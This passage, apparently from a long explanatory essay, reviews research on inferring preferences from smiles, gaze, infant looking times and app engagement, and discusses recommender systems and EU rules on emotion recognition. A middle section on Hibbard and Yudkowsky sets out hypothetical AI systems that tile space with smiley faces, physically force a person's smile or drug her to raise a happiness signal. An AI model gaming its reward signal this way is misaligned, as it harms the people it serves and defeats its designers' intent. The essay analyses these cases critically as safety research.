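Over half of the Spanish matches were preliminary rounds, and winning those may not have made the fighters very happy, but only 4 of the 13 gold medal winners gave a Duchenne smile either. Exhaustion may partly explain this, since 46 of the 55 winners had their mouths open and 34 had their heads down. The happiest fighters may also be the most likely to wave at the crowd, so these studies don't prove that an audience caused the smiles. They are stronger evidence that people can win something they badly want without smiling in the next few seconds.

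### How much a face reveals

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on facial expressions of six emotions, including happiness and anger. It examines how reliable an expression is (how often it appears when the emotion is present) and how specific it is (how rarely it appears when the emotion is absent). An observer needs both to calculate a likelihood ratio.

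An analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants tested how reliably facial expressions accompany emotions. The expected face appeared in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, and the correlation between the strength of the expression and the measured emotion averaged 0.31. Most studies don't report how often the face appears without the emotion, which is needed for an overall figure for specificity.

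How strongly a smile indicates happiness depends heavily on the missing number, how often unhappy people smile. Suppose that happy people smile 22% of the time in some situation. If unhappy people smile there 2% of the time, a smile multiplies the odds of happiness by 11, but if they also smile 22% of the time, it is no evidence of happiness. Even in the first case, a straight face is weak evidence of unhappiness. Happy people keep one 78% of the time and unhappy people 98% of the time, so it lowers the odds of happiness by only about a fifth.

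Some evidence suggests that smiles have poor specificity for happiness. Barrett and colleagues cite studies in which people produced Duchenne smiles on purpose when they weren't happy, and others in which such smiles signalled submission or friendliness. A summary from the Association for Psychological Science, *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, quotes them as saying that "it is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile". A smile can still be useful evidence without justifying confidence by itself, and Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict.

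Defenders of basic emotions have several explanations for why the expected face so often fails to appear. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* lists some of them, including measurement error, differences in facial muscles, attempts to control feelings, and display rules (a culture's norms about which feelings to show). These may all be real, but an observer usually sees only the resulting face and has to guess which rules were in force. If defenders can assume a hidden display rule whenever a smile is missing, no face could count against their theory, just as no behaviour could count against an unrestricted planner. The explanation is more convincing when there is evidence for the rule. For example, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review, reports that East Asian groups in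 particular tend to tone down their expressions.

Another reply is that six emotions are too few. *Mapping the Passions*, published in the same journal issue as Barrett and colleagues' review, proposes studying many more kinds of feeling and expression. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) did this for 22 pleasant emotions. They asked 163 Dutch speakers to sit alone in front of a camera and describe times when they had felt each one. The participants then picked the few seconds of each recording in which they thought they had expressed the emotion most strongly.

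| Relation to smiling | Examples |
|---|---|
| Smiling was distinctive (8 emotions) | Amusement, tenderness, triumph, sensory pleasure |
| Other movements were distinctive, but not smiling (9 emotions) | Gratitude, pride, hope, determination, moral elevation |
| No distinctive movement (5 emotions) | Admiration, awe, being moved, feeling respected |

Even where smiles were distinctive of an emotion, they were only slightly more common than usual. They appeared in 89% of the clips about amusement and were 21% more likely there than across all 22 emotions, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Smiles would presumably better separate pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones, but this study didn't compare those.

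The table is a problem for anyone hoping to learn people's values from their smiles. Gratitude, admiration and moral elevation (the feeling of seeing someone do something very good) seem closely connected to what people consider important, and amusement much less so. A machine that looked for smiles might learn which jokes the niece likes but not which people she admires.

### Faces as a training signal

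Researchers have nevertheless used faces to train machines. For *Learning via Social Awareness* (2018), Natasha Jaques and colleagues recorded the faces of a small group of people looking at simple sketches drawn by a program. They trained a second program to predict which sketches would produce positive expressions, and used its predictions to change what the first one drew. In separate tests, viewers rated the new sketches more highly than the original program's and reacted to them with more positive expressions.

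In 2020 Yuchen Cui and colleagues published a method called EMPATHIC. People watched a simulated taxi pick up passengers and run into obstacles, and their pay depended on how well the taxi did. A neural network learned to predict from their faces how good or bad each event had been for the taxi. It ranked the events better than chance, and the taxi improved its driving using live reactions. The same network could also help to judge the movements of a robot arm. The task was much easier than it would be in ordinary life, because the pay gave everyone a reason to want the same thing and the network didn't have to infer what each person valued.

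Later systems have far more data. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos of things like births, accidents and practical jokes. Human raters and a neural network described the faces, and a statistical model used the descriptions to predict what viewers in the same country said they had felt on average. When the model used only one person's face, the correlation between predicted and reported feelings was 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan, compared with the roughly zero expected if faces revealed nothing.

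Better software might not raise these figures much, because viewers reacted very differently to the same video. The researchers calculated that, with this much variation, predictions from a single face could reach a correlation of at most 0.38 for American viewers and about 0.18 for Japanese viewers.

Averaging many faces worked much better, with estimated correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. By Cowen and colleagues' formula, the average must include about six American viewers, or 32 Japanese ones, to capture half of the consistent variation in how people in that country react. Averaging can therefore help a film studio learn which scene made audiences cry, but it is less useful for reading one person's reaction.

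The instructions also told participants to "use your face expressively", so the results may be better than a hidden camera would get. A model trained in one country did worse in the other until the researchers adjusted for how intense expressions usually are in each. Without that adjustment, a model trained on Americans might underestimate how much Japanese people enjoy things.

Smiles can be more informative when the situation stays the same. In *Synchronous Smiles and Hearts*, a study of people meditating in pairs, software measured how much each person smiled. People who smiled more rated themselves happier afterwards, with a standardised effect of 0.50. Everyone had company, so company couldn't explain the differences as it did at the bowling alley. The way a smile moves may also be informative. Straulino, Scarpazza and colleagues (2025), in *The portrait of Dorian Gray*, found that spontaneous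 smiles were smaller and slower than posed ones, though someone who poses smiles often, such as a waiter who smiles for tips, could presumably learn to smile more slowly.

Software still has trouble with the last step, reading the face. Barrett and colleagues report that programs agree with expert coders on over 90% of facial movements in well-lit, posed pictures taken from the front, but that agreement fell below 83% in a 2017 contest with less controlled images. Manokara and colleagues used a commercial program that codes 25 movements, and kept only the 10 on which it agreed well enough with a human expert. Such programs can mistake a shadow for a muscle moving. (There was only one expert, so some of the errors may have been human.)

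### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the molecular smiley faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed making human happiness the basis of safe AI. His short article *Super-Intelligent Machines* suggested that simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would punish them.

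Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, replied that a superintelligent machine with smiles as its goal would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard thought this assumed a ridiculously bad smile recogniser. He answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than any human and would not classify a microscopic picture as a smile.

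Yudkowsky responded in a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*, that examples of happy and unhappy people don't determine how a recogniser will classify things unlike any of the examples, and that a powerful machine searching for the highest score may well find such things. This seems right, because high accuracy on ordinary faces shows only that a recogniser works on ordinary faces, and a machine that can rearrange matter could produce many other things. Jaques and colleagues' program also searched for whatever would score best on predicted expressions, but it was harmless because it could only draw.

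The molecular faces scenario depends on the smile being the goal. Suppose instead that a robot's goal is the niece's happiness, and that it uses her smiles as evidence. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that she is happy, and assumes that she smiles 60% of the time if she is happy and 20% if she isn't (invented numbers). A smile raises the probability to 0.75, and a straight face lowers it to 0.33. Looking at her can't raise the robot's estimate on average, because it expects a smile with a probability of 0.4, and 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.33 is still 0.5.

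Suppose the robot can push up the corners of her mouth. It should do so if its goal is to produce smiles, but if its goal is her happiness and its model accounts for the push, it gains nothing. The push guarantees a smile whether or not she is happy, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 0.5.

But if the robot keeps using 60% and 20% for smiles it produced itself, its estimate rises to 0.75 every time it pushes. It will then behave much like a robot whose goal is smiles. So treating smiles as evidence removes the incentive to fake them only if the machine has a good model of what causes them, including its own influence. The research on bowlers and medallists suggests that nobody has a very good model yet.

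If a drug really made the niece happy, her smile would be accurate evidence of happiness, and a robot whose only goal was happiness would have a reason to drug her. Russell's proposal avoids this in principle, because the robot's goal is to satisfy her preferences, and she may strongly prefer not to be drugged. The robot would have to learn that preference from something other than how much she smiled afterwards.

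### Limits in European law

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. One of the Act's recitals, which give the reasons for its rules, cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues identified in the research.

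The ban would still apply if the software became more accurate. The same recital also cites the intrusiveness of these systems and the power that employers and schools have over the people they would be watching. Outside work and education, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. An advertiser may film volunteers' faces to find out which advert they enjoy, provided it tells them about the system and meets the Act's other requirements.

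The Act's definition covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so software that detects anger only from written messages falls outside it. Detecting an obvious expression isn't emotion recognition either, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A tutoring program in a school may register that a pupil is smiling, but may not infer from her smile that she is enjoying the lesson. It is less clear how the ban would apply to a factory robot that, like EMPATHIC, derived a reward directly from workers' faces without naming an emotion.

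## Long looks

Liking, difficulty, surprise, threat and visual salience can all lengthen a look. Suppose a camera filming the niece as she unwraps her album records her eyes staying on the cover for six seconds. She may like it. She may also be trying to remember whether she already owns the album, or be surprised that her uncle has heard of the band. The skull on the front may alarm her, or the cover may just be the brightest thing on the table.

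### What holds the eye

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, used snack choices to separate some of these causes. They asked 39 Caltech students, who had not eaten for three hours, to rate 70 snacks from −10 to 10. The students then made 100 choices between two snacks while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Afterwards, they ate the snack they had picked in one of those choices.

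Among looks other than the first and last in each choice, a snack's own rating had no detectable effect on how long students looked at it. Looks were about 34 milliseconds longer for each point closer the two ratings were, and about 11 milliseconds longer for each point the snack in view was rated above the other. Difficulty therefore lengthened looks more than liking did. The first look went to the left-hand snack 74% of the time and to the higher-rated snack about half the time.

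People will also look longer at something they don't want if the task gives them a reason to. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) sometimes asked hungry people which of two snacks they would like to eat, and sometimes which they would rather avoid. People looked longer at the better snack when choosing what to eat, and at the worse one when choosing what to avoid. Liking is unlikely to explain the same pattern in another group, who compared circles filled with dots. They looked longer at the circle with more dots when asked which had more, and at the other circle when asked which had fewer.

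*The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making* (2021), which pools 122 results on eye movements, concludes that visual factors such as salience guide the eye at least as much as cognitive factors such as preferences. This helps explain the competition for eye-level shelves in shops. Threat is harder to tell from liking by gaze alone, because a wasp on the table holds the eye as well as a cake does. An observer usually has to see whether the person reaches out or draws back.

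Even a sensible shopper would look at things for several reasons. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, worked out where someone should look to choose well without wasting time. The best policy is to look at options that seem good but whose value is still uncertain. A shopper following it might barely glance at her favourite biscuits, because she already knows what they taste like.

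### A model of looking and choosing

Krajbich and colleagues' attentional drift-diffusion model describes how looks and liking combine in a choice. The chooser keeps a running total, x, of noisy evidence about which snack is better. It starts at 0. She takes the left snack if x reaches 1 and the right one if it reaches −1. In each millisecond, x changes by

d(r_left − θ r_right) + noise, while she looks left

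d(θ r_left − r_right) + noise, while she looks right

The two r's are her ratings of the snacks, and d sets the speed. The factor θ, between 0 and 1, discounts the snack she isn't looking at. If θ is 1, it makes no difference where she looks, and if θ is 0, she ignores the other snack completely. The best fit to all the students' choices had d = 0.0002, θ = 0.3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.02.

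Suppose she rates the crisps on the left 4 and the chocolate on the right 5. While she looks at the crisps, x rises on average by 0.0002 × (4 − 1.5) per millisecond, or 0.50 per second. While she looks at the chocolate, it falls by 0.76 per second. If she divides her time equally, x drifts towards the chocolate at 0.13 per second. If she spends 70% of her time on the crisps, it drifts towards the crisps at 0.12 per second, although she likes them less.

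The noise has a standard deviation of 0.63 after one second, which is large compared with these drifts, so x can easily reach the other barrier. If we treat each drift as a steady average, she picks the chocolate about 66% of the time in the first case and the crisps about 65% in the second.

With θ at 1, x would drift towards the chocolate at 0.20 per second wherever she looked, and she would pick it 73% of the time. Her choices would then follow the earlier softmax formula with a noise scale of one rating point, so the model is softmax choice with an added effect of gaze.

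Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to the even-numbered choices and tested it on the odd-numbered ones. It predicted the choices and their timing well, including that students picked the snack they had rated higher only 78% of the time. A θ of 0.3 fitted significantly better than 0 or 1. With θ at 1, the model also wrongly predicts that, for given ratings, the choice is unrelated to the last look and the total looking time. But when the researchers fitted the model to each student separately, the estimates of θ averaged 0.52 and varied widely.

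### Does looking create the preference?

A good fit doesn't prove that looking at the crisps makes anyone choose them. The chooser might look at them because she is already leaning towards them.

Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003), in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, argued that people look longer at what they prefer and that looking also strengthens the preference. They showed people two faces and asked which was more attractive. People looked at both faces equally at first, then increasingly at the one they were about to choose. When the faces were closely matched, people were looking at their eventual choice up to 83% of the time just before they answered. This "gaze cascade" was weaker when people had to say which face was rounder or less attractive. But only five people did each task.

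The researchers then tried to influence the choice. Two faces alternated on opposite sides of the screen, one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300. After six rounds, 59% of people's choices were for the face they had seen for longer. After two rounds, 51% were, no different from chance. When both faces appeared in the middle of the screen, so that nobody had to move their eyes, the figure was 46%. Longer exposure seems to have influenced the choice only when people had to move their eyes to the face.

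Later experiments generally found smaller effects. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2022) pooled experiments that manipulated attention during choices between two options. Showing one option for longer raised the chance of choosing it from 50% to 54.1%, and making it the last one people looked at raised the chance to 53.2%. Making it the first one they looked at had no detectable effect.

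These effects are hard to reconcile with a model in which people discount whatever they aren't looking at by 70%. To look for the reason, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, tested two of the model's predictions on data from several snack experiments. The model multiplies the value of the snack a person isn't looking at by θ, here 0.3. Looking at one of two snacks rated 2 therefore gives it an advantage of 1.4 (2 − 0.6), and looking at one of two rated 8 gives it an advantage of 5.6. The first prediction is that the last look is a better guide to the choice when both snacks are good, but this wasn't true in four sets of data.

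The second prediction is that if looking at a snack pushes people towards choosing it, someone who picks the snack she rated lower has probably spent an unusually long time looking at it. Zylberberg and colleagues found no such increase in looking time in any of seven analyses.

They propose instead that much of the gaze comes after the decision. A person settles on the crisps, looks at them about a third of a second later, and then presses the key. A model built on this idea, and fitted without any gaze data, reproduced the gaze cascade. It also explains why people asked to reject a snack look at the one they reject. But it can't be the whole explanation. In trials with two or three looks, a longer first look made people more likely to choose that snack, which the model doesn't reproduce. Sepulveda and colleagues had also found that their results held when they left out the last two looks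 of each trial.

The most recent experiment supports some causal effect of looking on choice. In *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects* (Le Pelley and Newell, 2026), people chose between a guaranteed number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. The computer usually waited until the person was looking at a particular option, then removed both and asked for a decision. When it interrupted people looking at the gamble, they treated a sure 100 points as equal to a 50% chance of 266. When it interrupted them looking at the sure points, the gamble had to offer 283. People had not looked longer overall at the option the computer targeted, so the last look seems to have caused the shift.

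Gaze is therefore a contaminated measure of preference. The observer in the museum treated a long look and a later return as separate pieces of evidence. Treating a shopper's gaze and purchase the same way is risky if bright packaging draws her eye and looking makes her slightly more likely to buy. Her purchase then seems to confirm the preference her gaze suggested, even though the packaging partly caused both. The error for one shopper is small. If she is indifferent between two snacks and picks the one displayed for longer 54.1% of the time, a softmax observer who ignores display time will conclude that she values that snack 0.16 units of noise more than the other.

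The effect may be larger online. According to Caltech's *Peripheral visual information affects choice*, gaze influenced choices twice as strongly when people could see only one option at a time, as is often the case in online shops.

### Babies, who can't be asked

Babies can't say what they like, so psychologists have relied heavily on how long they look at things. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out that a longer look may mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the tasks rarely distinguish between them. Researchers try to narrow the possibilities by controlling what the baby has already seen.

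| Reading of a longer look | What the baby sees | How the design helps |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Two things that are equally familiar | Neither is newer, so novelty can't explain the difference |
| Novelty | One thing until looking declines, then that thing and a new one | Renewed looking at the new thing shows that the baby can tell them apart |
| Violated expectation | A series of events, then two equally new endings | Only one ending conflicts with what came before |

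In the novelty design, babies who have fully taken in a picture tend to look longer at a new one, but babies who have only partly taken it in may look longer at the familiar one. In *Cues for Early Social Skills*, for example, 12 newborns who had seen a talking face with a direct gaze later looked at it for 41 seconds on average, compared with 27 seconds for a new face. The test becomes much easier to pass if a researcher counts a longer look at either image as a success. *ManyBabies 5*, a large collaborative study, is designed to find out when babies switch from the familiar to the new.

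Earlier ManyBabies projects repeated well-known studies in many laboratories at once. In 67 laboratories, babies on the whole preferred the high, sing-song speech that adults use with infants to ordinary adult speech. Zettersten, Cox and colleagues (2024) found that this agreed with a pooled analysis of other studies, in *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication*. But in 37 laboratories, babies did not show the expected preference for a character who helps another over one who hinders it. That study recorded which character babies chose, rather than how long they looked. McMillan and colleagues report that two further projects also produced null results or the opposite of what researchers had predicted.

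Even the speech preference reveals little about any one baby, because the measure is not very consistent when researchers test the same baby twice. As with faces, an average over many people can still be informative.

### What effort shows a ten-month-old

Babies also draw conclusions about what others want. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 80 ten-month-olds simple cartoons. In the first experiment, a circle jumped a low barrier to reach a square but refused a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach a triangle but refused a high one. The circle reached each goal equally often, so counting its successes would not reveal a preference.

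The barriers show how much the circle values each goal. Suppose they take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump, and the circle acts only when a goal's reward exceeds the effort. If it jumps the low barrier for the square but refuses the medium one, the square's reward is between 1 and 2. By the same reasoning, the triangle's reward is between 2 and 3, so the circle must prefer the triangle. Liu and colleagues express this as U = R − C, where U is the utility of an action, R is the reward of the goal and C is the cost of reaching it, here measured in effort. They propose that babies assume others maximise U and work backwards from the costs to the rewards, which is a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning.

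To test this, the researchers placed the circle on level ground between the square and the triangle, where both took the same effort to reach. Babies looked for 28 seconds on average when the circle went to the square and 22 seconds when it went to the triangle, which suggests they expected it to choose the triangle. The babies can't have been responding simply to novelty, because they had seen neither ending before.

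The circle might have seemed to prefer the triangle just because it jumped higher for it, so in the second experiment the circle climbed ramps of different steepness, and in the third it jumped across gaps of different widths. Babies again looked longer when the circle chose the less valued goal, by about 4 and 6 seconds respectively. Liu and colleagues had predicted only that there would be a difference in the first experiment, but they specified its direction in advance for the other two. That largely answers the worry that any long look could be counted as a success. Eighty babies is still a small sample compared with the ManyBabies projects, and the study doesn't show whether babies understand drawbacks other than physical effort, such as risk.

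### When two people look at each other

People, unlike the snacks and cartoons, can look back. When two people hold each other's gaze, each knows the other can see it, so the look is partly a message. A couple saying goodbye on a station platform may do it out of affection, and two boxers at a weigh-in out of hostility. A manager may stare at a junior colleague until the colleague lowers his eyes, to show who is in charge.

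It is hard to tell affection from hostility by the length of a look, since affectionate couples and hostile boxers may both hold one for ten seconds. An observer who is confident that a couple at a train station are fond of each other is relying on the setting, their suitcase and whatever else she knows about them.

The history between two people usually matters most in interpreting a long look, followed by their faces, how close they stand and what they do next. Looking away can be especially informative. In a contest for dominance, the first person to look away concedes, whereas someone gazing at their partner can glance at a departure board and look back without conceding anything. Manners also affect what looking away means. A junior colleague who grew up lowering his eyes to older people may be showing respect, and a manager who doesn't know that may wrongly think he was arguing with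 her and has backed down.

### What a machine can gain from gaze

For a program that learns from choices, the most useful thing a gaze record adds may be timing, which can hint at the strength of a preference. In Krajbich and colleagues' data, choices took about 211 milliseconds less for each extra point of difference between the two snacks' ratings. If one shopper takes the crisps a second sooner than another, a program could reasonably guess that her preference is stronger, but it should treat this only as a guess, because the slower shopper may have been daydreaming. Zylberberg and colleagues found that some people's response times hardly varied with the value of the snacks.

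Gaze can also help a machine predict what a person is about to do. If she looks at the crisps before reaching for them, a robot can start moving the bowl towards her. But the robot still needs to know what she is doing. If she is clearing out a cupboard, she may look at a packet because she is about to throw it away, and a robot that assumed she wanted to eat it would serve it to her instead.

A program can use the whole association between gaze and choice to predict a choice, but to correct past choices for the influence of gaze it has to use only the causal part, which is much smaller. With θ at 0.3, the model predicts that someone who rates two snacks 5 each and spends 60% of her time looking at the left one will pick it about 67% of the time. Experiments that deliberately showed one option for longer raised its share of choices to only about 54%. A program that relied on the model for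 the correction would attribute too much of her choice to where she looked and underestimate how much she liked the snack.

Machines that track gaze can also influence the answers they collect. Le Pelley and Newell's computer changed people's choices just through the timing of its questions. An assistant that asks someone to choose between a safe investment and a risky one could do the same, even if nobody designed it to. A partial remedy would be to ask several times, half while the person is looking at the safe investment and half while looking at the risky one.

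## Clicks and time spent

Apps can record attention without an eye tracker by timing how long each post stays on the screen. They also log clicks, likes, replies and how soon people come back. Companies call these measures engagement and use them to estimate what people want to see.

### From a click to a ranking

Suppose a woman opens a video app. The app has far more videos than she could browse, so a recommender system chooses a few and ranks them. It first picks a smaller set of candidates, some from accounts she follows and some similar to videos she has watched before. For each candidate, a model trained on many people's logs predicts the probability that she will like it, reply to it or watch it to the end. The system multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each video and shows her the videos with the highest totals. The app then logs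 what she does next.

The social network X's feed combines posts from accounts a person follows with posts from the rest of the network, according to *x-algorithm*, the documentation for the code that xAI published in 2026. A single model based on xAI's Grok language model predicts how the person will engage with each post, and the post's score is a weighted sum of those predictions. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* dates the first release of this code to January.

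The system that Twitter published in 2023 instead used hundreds of features that engineers had designed by hand. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* gives two of its weights, about +75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with and about −369 for a report. If a post had a 1% chance of getting such a reply and a 0.1% chance of being reported, the reply would add 0.75 to its score and the report would subtract 0.37. A reply had the same weight whether it was friendly or angry.

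The choice of signals matters as well as their weights. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted with approval that the 2023 system apparently didn't predict whether people would pause on a post. People pause to stare at trashy posts they would never share. By contrast, TikTok's formula combined predicted likes, comments and playing time, according to a newspaper report described by Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) in *Automating Automaticity*.

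Companies test changes to a feed by showing the old and new versions to two random groups of users. If people with the new version stay longer or come back more often, the company usually concludes that they like it better.

The program predicts what the woman on the bus will do, which is her policy, and uses the company's weights in place of her reward function. This is not inverse reinforcement learning, because nobody has tried to work out what she wants to get from the videos.

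### The smart pantry

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes an imaginary smart pantry that records what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry reliably orders milk and finds new foods that she likes. But she can't stop eating Doritos when they are in front of her, and she used to limit herself by buying only a few small bags. The pantry replaces these with large bags, then orders more of them, and she ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants to.

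The pantry predicts her eating very well, and better predictions would only make it run out of Doritos less often. Its makers wanted it to stock what she prefers, but their data cover only what she eats. In an inversion problem like this one, the aim is to learn about a mental state that the data don't measure, so someone has to infer it from behaviour.

The article compares this to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return. To calculate the distance to the nearest object from that time, the commander needs to know the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Recording more echoes wouldn't help without knowing that speed. Similarly, inferring preferences from empty bags requires a theory of how preferences lead to eating. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner is the general form of that missing theory.

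Inversion problems can also arise without temptation. Hospitals want software that reproduces a radiologist's best judgement of an X-ray, but developers usually train it on the diagnosis the radiologist gave. Radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. Software that predicted their diagnoses perfectly would also reproduce the errors they made when tired.

A little theory can still help. Eye-tracking studies showed that people click on the top search results partly because of their position. Search engine designers were able to correct for this without knowing much else about what people were thinking.

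### Chips, salad and two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turns one such theory into a mathematical model. It starts with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping he will move it out of her reach. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, he could refill it without worrying that she wanted it taken away.

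A user in their model has two selves. The impulsive self responds only to the item in front of her. The reflective self looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four numbers describe her situation:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | The average value of an item to her reflective self while she is still interested |
| W | What she would get from spending the same time on something else |
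| q | The probability, after each item, that she is still interested |
| p | The probability that an item makes her go straight on to the next one without thinking about whether to stop |

Her average session then has two parts:

items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part lasts until she has had enough. It contains 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. In the second part she gets nothing more from the videos but keeps watching until one fails to hook her. She watches p/(1 − p) of these extra items on average and loses W on each, because she could have been doing something else.

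Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. She wants to watch 10 items on average and gains 0.5 from each, or 5 in total. Each item beyond those loses her 1. If p is 0.5, she watches 11 items on average, for a net gain of 4. If p is 0.9, she watches 19 and ends up 4 worse off than if she had never opened the app. A company that looked only at session length would see it rise by nearly three quarters.

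### Why she quits altogether

In the model, though, the company would never see those 19 items, because the reflective self knows what opening the app will lead to and doesn't open it if the expected net utility is negative.

As the company makes its videos harder to stop watching, her sessions get longer until p reaches 5/6, when she watches 15 items on average and her net utility is 0. If p rises any further, she stops using the app. In the company's data, she seems more and more satisfied until the day she leaves. She would have the 19-item session only if she misjudged how hard it would be to stop, or if something drew her back despite her decision to stay away, such as a friend sending her a video.

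The company can't detect the problem from session length, because better videos can lengthen her sessions by the same amount.

| Change to the videos | p | q | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
| They hold her interest for longer | 0.50 | 0.93 | 15 | 6 |
| They are harder to stop watching | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |

The model explains why some of the heaviest users of an app suddenly delete it. It is less able to explain why people who regret every evening they spend on an app open it again the next day, since someone who could accurately predict her own utility wouldn't do that. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out habits that build up over time, which may be a large part of the explanation.

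### When engagement is a good guide

They prove that content chosen to maximise engagement can be worse for users than the best available content in only two ways. It may be harder to stop watching, or it may hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. An example of the second is a series of ten videos on fixing a tap when one short video would have been enough.

Engagement is therefore a good guide if nothing on the app is very hard to stop watching and all items have about the same value. Suppose p is never above 0.05, all values are within 0.02 of 1.5, and the best content for a user would keep her for 11 items. By their formula, maximising engagement instead would lower her net utility of about 5.5 by at most 0.52.

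Making content harder to resist can be good for people, because what hooks them may also be what they enjoy. In the example with q at 0.9, suppose that raising p from 0 to 1 also raises v steadily from 1.5 to 2.5. The best p for the user is then about 0.68. She watches about two more videos per visit than she wants to, but the better videos more than make up for it. Sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.93, by which point she has lost the whole gain. A company that tried to eliminate regretted viewing would also miss the best p, because regretted viewing is zero when the user never opens the app.

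Other behaviour can help to tell content that people merely find hard to stop watching (chips) from content they value (salad). If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, its content has probably become harder to stop watching. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, they were probably no longer interested. And if autoplay lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science, the gossip is probably more like chips.

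Even the number of videos on offer can affect whether the impulsive or the reflective self chooses. If each of five thumbnails has a 20% chance of tempting the impulsive self, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will. Offering more videos gives the reflective self better options but also makes the impulsive self more likely to choose.

### Facebook's feed and its friend suggestions

If impulsive behaviour is a worse guide to what people want, programs that learn from it should make worse recommendations than programs that learn from deliberate behaviour. Agan and colleagues tested this on Facebook by looking for bias towards people of the user's own race. They compared the main feed, which learns from how people react to friends' posts as they scroll, with People You May Know, which learns from decisions about whom to add as a friend. In a survey of 300 people, users reported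 thinking harder about adding friends.

The researchers recorded the first 60 posts in the feeds of 662 American users and asked them to rate each post that came from a person, on a scale from 1 (can skip) to 7 (definitely want to see). Among posts that a user wanted to see equally, the feed ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. The researchers found no detectable bias in the friend suggestions that 436 users also went through, and they could rule out an own-race advantage of more than about 0.19 places there.

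A second audit covered 200 users in India and compared Hindus and Muslims. The feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. The researchers again detected no bias in the friend suggestions, but with so few users they couldn't rule out an advantage of up to 0.84 places.

For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each user had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts that users said they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed, and 59.9% of the ten posts that users had reacted to or commented on.

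Users may have hidden their prejudices when rating the posts, but when the researchers asked 50 of them what the study was about, none mentioned race. A more serious problem is that users rated their desire to see each post but their familiarity with each suggested friend, so the two comparisons don't hold the same thing constant. The feed may also favour close friends, who are more often of the user's own race. The bias remained when the researchers excluded relatives, but that doesn't account for best friends.

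A laboratory experiment avoided these problems by attaching names at random to film recommendations. The names suggested the recommender's race and gender. Among 981 people choosing films, those in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender was like them, compared with 1.4 points for those with plenty of time. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the figures were 0.5 points for those in a hurry and 0.8 for those with plenty of time, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Programs that learned from the hurried choices were more biased in both experiments, but the evidence that haste makes people themselves more biased is weaker.

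### Paying people to leave

Researchers can test whether time on an app makes people better off by paying some of them to stop using it. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, describes an experiment that Hunt Allcott and three other economists published in 2020. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to leave for four weeks, and the median answer was $100. The economists randomly chose half of those who asked for less than $102 and paid them to leave. These people became happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed than those who stayed. The improvement was 25–40% of what therapy typically achieves.

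According to *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023), people who had taken a break from Facebook used it 22% less afterwards, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit. Yet they still wanted a median of about $86 to leave for another month. Sunstein suggests that they may have started from the amount they had asked for before and adjusted it a little. They may also have valued things that questions about mood don't measure. For instance, people who left knew less about politics, and some may have been willing to feel slightly worse to follow the news or keep up with relatives.

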